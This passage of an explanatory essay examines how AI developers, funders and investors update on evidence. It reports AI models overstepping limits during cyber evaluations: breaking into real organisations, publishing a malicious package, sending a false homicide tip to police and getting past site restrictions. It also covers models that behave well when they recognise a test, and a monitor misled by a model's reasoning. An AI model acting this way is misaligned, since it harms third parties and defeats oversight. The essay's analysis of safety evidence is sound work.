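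Developers had to judge whether a model that did well on these proxies would really help a novice build a weapon. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company said it could not rule the risk out, and explained at the time that its policy required stronger protections for any model that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold.

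The protections included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. They also included classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to use a moderate amount of extra computing power and to block some harmless requests.

Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections is weaker evidence that it responded to test results than it appears. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model these protections even if it had not yet established a need for them. It wanted to have them ready before they became necessary, and to practise using them. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence that the tests mattered, because that model improved less than Opus 4 and Anthropic judged that it did not come near the threshold.

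### OpenAI's first "High" classification

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks there. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it treated the model as High anyway, for the first time. The test results were mixed:

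| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No better than earlier models, but above the average human score of 40% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | Above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
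| Ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 |
| Trials by seven biosecurity experts | Average success of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 |

The experts thought the agent could do days of research in minutes. But they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months, and they thought an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills.

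OpenAI based its decision on an incremental improvement over models that were already close to the threshold. It argued that each recent gain might look minor, but several together could take a model over the threshold. This reasoning guards against dismissing weak signals one at a time. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 0.8% and then sees three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Its estimate should rise to 1.06%, above a 1% threshold, even though none of the results would be surprising on its own.

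OpenAI soon gave gpt-5-thinking the same classification in almost the same words. Neither company attached a probability to its judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI thought there was a 2% or a 40% chance that its model could help a novice. Either figure might have justified the same safeguards.

### From thresholds to risk reports

Once a developer stops arguing that its model lacks a dangerous ability, its case for safety depends on its safeguards, so a fault in them becomes important evidence too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such fault, which Anthropic discovered in 2026. The company had a Claude model search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along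 with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but now thought it more likely that similar faults remained undiscovered. Both conclusions are reasonable. The conversations were reassuring about misuse, but the company had taken a long time to notice the gap, which is a reason to doubt its ability to catch its own mistakes. Anthropic also corrected its February risk report.

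That report was part of a change in how Anthropic presents safety decisions. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months, in addition to the system cards for each new model. Anthropic's February 2026 report includes an overall assessment of risk and a judgement of whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic therefore has to consider the situation as a whole, whereas the 2025 decision depended on whether a model might have passed a threshold.

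In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the August 2026 edition considers both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's models add given that other companies' models exist. Choosing one measure over the other can change a decision without any new evidence about the model. If nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway, a safeguard on one company's model prevents only a tenth of it, and the probability of harm needed to justify the safeguard rises from 1% to 10%. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

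### METR's review of a staff survey

METR's review of part of the February report shows in unusual detail how a developer gets from evidence to a safety judgement. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

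METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the crucial question for employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 0.1% and one who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer. If a developer's threshold for action is anywhere near 1%, even a unanimous result would not show whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

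Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it, but the report still stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its May 2026 summary, METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. It would have been accurate to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

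One missing answer can change an average substantially, even if it would hardly affect a vote. If 15 of 16 employees thought the chance was 0.1% and the other thought it was 50%, their average would be 3.2%. Without the 50% answer, it would be 0.1%.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees who gave worrying answers, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. Even if nobody felt pressured, checking only the worrying answers was a problem. If a fifth of the employees had misunderstood the question, about two of the 11 who gave reassuring answers would have misunderstood it too, and nobody asked them. Such a check can remove false alarms but can't find false reassurance, which is the opposite of what a developer would want if missing a danger is the worse mistake.

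The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The introduction described the survey to employees as a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, given its earlier trial with software developers.

Besides objecting to the survey, METR questioned Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for other fields. Anthropic had assumed that a model able to automate dangerous biology or hacking research would be able to automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing every researcher. If AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, the dangers that worried Anthropic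 could still arise.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. This evidence included METR's own measurements of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible account of the model automating research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Much of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's later agreement does not show that the company had enough evidence at the time.

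A few quiet months after a model's release are better evidence about some dangers than others. Anyone who automated a field of research with a public model would have good reason to announce it, so silence is fairly good evidence that nobody has. Sabotage by the model would be harder to notice. If a model prone to sabotage had a 20% chance of causing a visible incident in its first few weeks, a quiet start would favour the model being safe by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. METR (2026) separately reviewed the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and said it would have been less confident in its low risk estimate without the model's quiet first weeks.

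METR had been more satisfied with Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence rigorous enough to support Anthropic's conclusion. The sabotage report covered a different danger and weaker models, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's standards fell. A low estimate of risk needs better evidence as models improve, and Anthropic expected judgements about automated research to become much more ambiguous.

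Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could veto publication of the May review. Anthropic let METR publish it without redactions, but a developer with a veto can keep the most damaging reviews to itself. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording, in which employees could give any percentage or at least choose an option below 1%.

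### Passing a test that the model recognises

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a safety test 95% of the time. A badly behaved one passes 30% of the time when it is unaware of the test, but always passes when it is aware. If a is the chance that it recognises the test, it passes with probability

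0.30 × (1 − a) + 1 × a = 0.30 + 0.70a.

The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95 divided by this number. The table shows what happens to someone who starts out 80% sure that the model is well behaved:

| Chance that a badly behaved model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | 93% | 22% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 85% | 36% |
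| 90% | 1.02 | 80% | 74% |

At 50% awareness, a pass should raise her confidence by five points, while a failure should lower it by 44.

Adding more tests may not help much if a badly behaved model can recognise them. If it could not, and the tests were independent, three passes in a row would have a likelihood ratio of about 32. If there is a 50% chance that it recognises all three tests, and otherwise it recognises none, the ratio falls to 1.7, barely higher than for one pass. A less recognisable test would provide more evidence than many extra versions of the same one.

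Developers have sometimes discounted test results because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Willison quotes the 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic chose not to report full results from tests of extreme misbehaviour because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. In 2026, METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more.

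System cards in 2026 continue to report signs that models recognise tests, but these reports don't directly show the chance that matters, which is how likely a badly behaved model is to recognise a test. Evaluators often look for remarks about testing in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Counting these remarks may underestimate how often models recognise tests, because a model may do so without writing it down. A badly behaved model might be especially unlikely to mention it.

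The calculation also assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. It can behave worse if it is acting as if its actions in the test have no real consequences.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's set-up had left it connected. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

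In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the next six weeks. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two problems with the models' behaviour as well as a security failure. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

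Anthropic based its July explanation on what the models wrote in their chains of thought. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but it might have written this whether it believed it or was making an excuse to continue. The statement was therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

Researchers got better evidence by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and editing what it saw. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

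One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the same mistake as the company's investigators had in July. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the claims about a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Anthropic described the incidents as more severe cases of problems it already knew about, and said they had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. This revises L in the rule for safeguards, which lowers the threshold for action even if the estimated chance of misbehaviour stays the same. The investigation also found evidence about that chance. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30%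 of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic was cautious about what the 30% meant for the real world.

How rare such behaviour seems depends on which runs an evaluator counts. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or 0.004%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The two figures measure different things, because AISI's covers a single exercise and a broader range of actions. Even so, an evaluator who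 had taken the first figure as the chance of trouble whenever a model can reach the internet would have greatly underestimated the risk in AISI's exercise.

### A warning within the noise

Anthropic also traced part of the problem to a decision it made before releasing Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model. It trained one on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for giving up honestly. It trained the other without those tasks and also penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions.

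The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and the model still scored about as well as its predecessor. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

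Treating the small difference in scores as weak evidence was correct. But a difference within the noise is also weak evidence that the two versions are equally safe, and the possible harm was much greater than the inconvenience of a less usable model. Anthropic also had only weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, which was one of its reasons for dropping them, and it later decided that they had not been particularly responsible. The employees' preference was stronger evidence, but it could have been due to the penalty on unnecessary questions, since the two versions differed in that too.

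The decision may have looked better at the time than it does in hindsight. Anthropic says it had little evidence that the tasks would help. Still, training a third version with both the tasks and the new penalty would have been a cheap way to learn more.

### Live websites and a false police tip

Anthropic's changes in August mainly concerned cybersecurity evaluations and risky training. It had paused its outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it built a classifier that stops a run when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also asked partners to confirm beforehand that each task was solvable and to tell models not to use the internet, instead of telling them they had no access. It paused higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks.

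In October, Anthropic disclosed a wider range of unintended behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than the attacks it had already reported, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

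On 18 July an Anthropic model used a Philadelphia police website to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip and notified the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, Ava Mitchell (2026) argued that nobody can warn people about a false tip while its source is unknown.

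The delay also affects how the company learns. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 5% of transcripts, and one transcript in the full set contains serious misbehaviour. The reviewer has a 95% chance of missing it, so finding nothing is only about 1.05 times as likely when there is no misbehaviour as when there is one such transcript. Before the summer, the lack of known incidents therefore gave the company little reason for confidence.

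### A changed belief or a changed procedure

Anthropic changed its procedures by cutting off live web access, but this does not by itself show that the company had changed its beliefs. A developer whose estimate of the risk had not changed might do the same after bad publicity had made another incident more damaging to it, or after finding a cheaper way to run its tests offline.

The company's written statements are better evidence that its beliefs changed. It withdrew its July explanation and described the experiments that had persuaded it to. It also concluded that removing the training tasks had been a mistake and that improving its cyber defences was even more urgent than it had believed. These admissions reflect badly on the company, which makes them more credible than a general statement that safety matters. However, they are still the company's own account, written after the event,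 with no earlier probabilities to compare it with.

The order of the changes suggests that Anthropic generalised gradually from the first incidents. In August it restricted internet access mainly in hacking tests, where the known incidents had happened, and by October it had cut live web access across its internal evaluations. Anthropic may have underreacted in August if the first incidents already showed that Claude would ignore limits in other settings. But a model attacking a company in a hacking exercise is only moderate evidence that it will submit false forms elsewhere, and removing live web access from every evaluation makes the tests less like real use.

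METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. It could ask those employees what they expected before July, but hindsight will distort their memories. A future decision would be a better test. Anthropic says that as it trains more powerful models, it won't again accept the kind of compromise it made with Mythos 5. If it records its estimates the next time a more usable version scores slightly worse on alignment, outsiders will be able to compare what it believed with what it released.

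## How philanthropic funders and investors respond

Evidence about AI also reaches funders, who don't test or train models themselves. The best-documented case among philanthropic funders is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which has funded AI safety since 2015. Its leaders have published what they spent, what they changed and why, but not the probabilities behind their decisions.

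### Coefficient Giving's spending

In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its grantmaking in those two fields reports these commitments:

| Field | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

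In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. It recently approved $160 million, nearly as much as it committed to this work in 2024, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Coefficient Giving now decides on grants faster. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wanted to start an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million. One of its teams now works only on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for both earlier and later dates.

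In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. He expected some staff to work on creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. Giving did rise dramatically, but an outsider can't tell whether Berger's colleagues changed their minds about AI, found more good projects than he expected, or had more money.

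A larger budget explains some of the 2025 increase in AI funding, but not most of it. Berger reports that total giving rose by over 50% that year, to over $1 billion. Funding for the AI work in the table grew by 109%, while other giving grew by about 30% if we treat Berger's figures as exact.

Even the rest need not reflect shorter timelines. According to Berger, by early 2025 better models had made experimental safety research more tractable, so the main constraints were now money and talent rather than a lack of useful research directions. Spending on technical safety research alone rose from $46 million to $157 million that year. A funder who still expected transformative AI in 2050 could have increased spending for the same reason.

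### Five reasons that share a cause

The head of AI grantmaking gives two main reasons for urgency, one of which is that transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had thought. Experts have revised their timelines, and the head's own have shortened too, largely because of progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, revenue growth at AI companies and daily use of AI.

The five signals are far from independent. Coding agents are part of the progress in capabilities, companies earn revenue by selling them, and a grantmaker who uses AI every day notices the same improvement. Suppose a funder starts with a 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years and considers each signal twice as likely if transformative AI is coming than if it is not. Five independent signals would raise the estimate to 78%. If the five carry only as much information as two independent signals,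 the estimate should rise to 31%.

The experts' revisions overlap most with the other evidence. George Rosenfeld, the deputy director of the same grantmaking, relies on METR's time-horizon graph and Cotra's revised forecast in a letter explaining his views to friends and family. Cotra had revised that forecast partly because of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, though Cotra also had other evidence. Berger's letter includes the METR graph too, with Opus 4.6 at the top. A reader who treats the graph, Cotra, Rosenfeld and Berger as four separate signals is therefore counting one very imprecise measurement several times.

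Revenue is the most independent of the five, because customers could have declined to pay for models that did well on benchmarks. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later, and had reportedly reached $45 billion by May 2026. This growth is good evidence that people find the models useful, but weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do nearly all human work, since a product can sell very well without coming close to that.

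Personal experience with AI is harder to weigh as evidence. Rosenfeld wrote that, as of March 2026, he did not yet find AI very useful for his work. Some months later, the head of the team listed daily use as a reason for shorter timelines. The models had improved in between, and the two have different jobs. Rosenfeld sets his experience aside because he thinks the trend matters more, which may be right. But if finding AI useful is evidence for short timelines, finding it unhelpful must be evidence against them, and a funder who counts personal experience only when it is impressive will end up with timelines that are too short.

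### Coming to believe it

Rosenfeld writes in *A personal letter on transformative AI* that the arguments first sounded to him like science fiction. Over two years of working on Coefficient Giving's AI programme, his more conservative predictions kept proving too low, and he came to believe that the extreme scenarios were plausible and might be close. His best guess in April 2026 was that the world was about to change radically, and he compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic. He found it "strange, and lonely" to hold this view without sharing it with people he cared about.

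Berger similarly says he began each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, and each year it didn't. If both men remember correctly, they underreacted, since they kept making errors in the same direction. Neither published dated probabilities, so nobody can check how large the errors were or whether hindsight has distorted their memories.

A person who has been too cautious several times may correct by the right amount or may start to assume that every trend will continue. Berger acknowledges in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation can drive bubbles.

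Rosenfeld was helping to make grants while he was still sceptical. This was consistent, because a small chance of great harm can justify a grant as well as a safeguard. The head of AI grantmaking says most of the team's work would be worth doing even under long timelines, so one can infer little about the staff's beliefs from total spending.

The timing of a foundation's grants is evidence of how soon it expects transformative AI. Suppose a foundation can make a grant now or invest the money for two years at 10% a year and make a grant 21% larger. If transformative AI arrives in the meantime, the later grant comes too late to help. If the chance of that is 10%, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09 times as much as giving now, but if the chance is 25%, waiting is worth only 0.91 times as much. The foundation should stop waiting once its estimate passes about 17%, so on these assumptions a modest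 change in timelines could change when it spends its entire budget.

But Coefficient Giving's second reason for urgency would also favour spending early, whatever happens to AI capabilities. The organisation expects a wave of new donors and wants grantees to be large enough by then to use the new money well. Hiring and planning take time, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. This reason also fits Coefficient Giving's decision to expand its giving to global health and farm animal welfare.

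The two reasons are separate but depend on some of the same facts. Berger expects the AI boom to produce much of the new philanthropy. If AI companies lost most of their value, fewer donors would appear, and the revenue evidence for short timelines would probably look weaker too.

Coefficient Giving is also unusual among funders because it already had a decade of experience and specialist staff when the evidence changed. A foundation or government department starting from nothing might reach the same beliefs but have nobody to act on them.

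### An experiment with Brazilian officials

In contrast, researchers were able to run randomised experiments with local governments in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) first studied the beliefs of 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors. The officials estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid lottery tickets, each a chance to win a trip to the United States, to learn the result of a real study. Most received the result whatever they bid, so the experiment also covered officials who were less keen to learn it.

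On average, officials gave the study about a third of the weight and their earlier estimate about two-thirds. The average hides large differences:

| Response to the study | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| No change | 28% |
| Moved part of the way towards the result | 43% |
| Moved past the result | 13% |
| Moved away from the result | 15% |

Some of the odd responses may be due to rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1 standard deviations. The experiment also did not measure how sure officials were, so those who did not update may have already had good reason to be confident.

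Officials gave larger studies more weight, but the increase was too small. One study covered 1,420 children in Colombia and another covered 130 in Jamaica. If precision depends only on sample size, the ratio w / (1 − w), where w is the weight on the study, should be 10.9 times as high for the Colombian study as for the Jamaican one. Hjort and colleagues found that it was only 1.8 times as high. At that ratio, an official who gave the Jamaican study a weight of 0.33 would have given the Colombian one 0.47, when it should have received 0.84.

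This is variance neglect, which Vivalt and Coville found in their experiments with development professionals. Their participants also gave good news more weight than bad. Hjort and colleagues found no sign of that bias, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

The second experiment tested whether research changes what governments do. At a convention for newly elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session. A presenter described studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and handed out a short summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

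Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. Attending raised a municipality's chance of using such reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 32%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21. Because most invited mayors did not attend, inviting a mayor raised adoption by only about four points.

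The session also changed beliefs. Mayors and their finance staff both gave estimates of how much the letters would help that were closer to the session's figure than the control group's estimates were. But the new beliefs may not have caused the new policy, because the session could have worked by reminding mayors that the letters existed or by making tax collection seem more urgent. The session had no effect on financial incentives for taxpayers, another common policy, which is some evidence against the urgency explanation.

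Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, and the presenter showed mayors an example. An AI evaluation seldom comes with a response that is so easy to adopt. A funder who learns that a model can help with virology still has to work out what to pay for, find someone to do it and defend the cost. An evaluation report alone will probably have a smaller effect than the presentation to mayors did, though naming an affordable response would probably increase it.

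### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Investors can act within minutes, and market prices publicly reflect their decisions. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable reasoning model. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* calls it the biggest one-day loss of value ever for a US company.

DeepSeek's R1 was an impressive model, but this good news about AI capabilities came with a huge loss for Nvidia, which sells AI developers most of their chips. According to most commentators, DeepSeek's claim that it had used cheaper, less capable chips made investors fear that large technology companies would buy fewer of Nvidia's best ones.

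The delay is puzzling, because specialists had been discussing R1 all week. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store. Investors may have underreacted for a week and then caught up, or they may have reacted to the attention itself. They may also have learned something new from the app's popularity and from outside analyses of the model.

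Nvidia's shares partly rebounded the next day. Fortune (2025) reports that they had recovered most of the loss by 21 February, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought investors had misunderstood R1. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the shares were up 58% a year after the fall, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of a "massive overreaction". Neither man is a neutral judge, because Huang's company sells chips and Hassabis runs a laboratory that competes with R1's developer.

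Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record* reports that Nvidia's shares fell almost 40% from their January high to a low in April, amid trade restrictions and a wider fall in technology shares, before closing at a record in June. Because so much else affected the price, the recovery is weak evidence of whether investors had judged R1 correctly.

### What a fall in price can and can't show

A share price depends on how likely investors think each possible future is, how much profit the company would make in it, and how heavily they discount distant or risky profits. A new model can change any of these. It may show that AI is more capable than they thought, that rivals can copy it cheaply, that customers will pay less for it, or that governments are likely to restrict chip sales.

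The same news can therefore move two prices in opposite directions. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that US companies whose business was highly exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to others around DeepSeek's release. They stood to benefit from a cheap model. Nvidia's share price alone was a poor guide to what the release meant for AI, because the news was mostly bad for one seller of AI hardware.

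People can also easily mistake a reasonable fear for an overreaction. Suppose Nvidia would be worth 100 if demand for its chips kept growing and 30 if cheap models destroyed much of that demand. At a 10% chance of the bad outcome, the shares should trade at 93. A 17% fall takes them to about 77, which implies a 33% chance of the bad outcome. Even if that estimate were exactly right, demand would keep growing two times out of three. The shares would then recover, and people would say investors had panicked.

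Evidence of overreaction has to come from many events. If Nvidia's shares regularly fell on news of cheap models and then did better than similar shares over the following month, investors could have made money by betting on the rebound, and the falls would have been too large. Researchers would need to choose the events and the period for measuring the rebound in advance, or they could pick the cases that fit.

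The Chinese company Moonshot AI's later release of Kimi K3 offers a rough comparison. Nvidia's stock fell 4.6%, and the reaction was almost immediate, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

Kimi K3 came with no comparable claim about cheap training. Investors may also have worried less because Nvidia had recovered in 2025. Other important news arrived during both periods, so two events are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

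### Bond yields around model releases

Government bonds avoid some of these problems, because their payments do not depend on any AI company's profits. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) used them to look for investors' beliefs about AI's effect on the whole economy. Investors have less reason to save for the future if they expect AI to make everyone richer or fear that it will kill everyone, so either belief should raise interest rates.

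In the July 2026 version, the two economists examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They added up the daily changes in bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and repeated this with 30 days on each side. To see whether chance could explain the result, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and ran the same calculation on each.

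Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, which is enough to raise the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%. The decline lasted for roughly six weeks after the release. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a movement this large would occur on random dates about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% of the time with the longer one.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell clearly only around the first group, which seemed to be good news about the pace of AI. One would expect this pattern if investors were responding to AI, but the simple theory predicts that yields would rise.

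Taken literally, a standard economic model implies that each release lowered expected annual growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers may seem surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations.

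AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the incomes of those who buy safe bonds, who would then save more. The gains may go to wealthy households that save much of what they receive. Or AI may make the government's debt safer. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. On this view, yields fall because investors have become more optimistic. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt was safer.

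Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, made the more basic objection that nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that their developers kept the weights private. He added open-weight models, bringing the total to 47. Over the shorter window, yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, though the rise was less certain. The overall effect was roughly zero. He also found that the direction in which the Metaculus forecast had moved made no meaningful difference.

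If investors were responding to AI capability itself, open and closed models would probably not have opposite effects. Investors might expect the profits from each to go to different people, or the two kinds of release might coincide with different economic news. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add models from Meta and DeepSeek, which leaves the disagreement unresolved.

Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so with the longer window, a typical trading day that year falls within nearly four windows. The regression can separate the effects of overlapping releases only by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. Dropping any one date changes the result little, but dropping certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. Yields also begin to fall 10 to 15 days before a release, which could be because information leaks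 early or could have another cause.

The study found no clear pattern in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 around the same releases. Shareholders may still have taken the releases into account, because share prices may already have reflected the progress they expected, and good and bad news for a company can cancel out.

A model release is also a poor stand-in for an evaluation result, because scores are announced alongside new products, pricing and publicity. A better test would use results that an outside evaluator publishes separately from a release, such as METR's time-horizon estimates. Researchers could collect forecasts beforehand to measure how surprising each result was, then track the prices of chipmakers' shares, shares in companies that use AI, and long-term bonds over the next few hours. If all three moved in proportion to the surprise and the changes lasted, that would be much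 better evidence that investors had changed their beliefs about AI capability.

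## How surprising results change what researchers work on

Researchers' choices depend partly on what funders will pay for, but a surprising result can also lead them to drop a method they have spent years learning, or to rush to study a topic that hardly existed a month earlier. AI safety has well-documented cases of both from early 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its main method after disappointing tests, and a strange finding called emergent misalignment attracted researchers from many organisations.

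### Comparing two directions

A team choosing what to work on can compare

expected value = chance of success × value of success.

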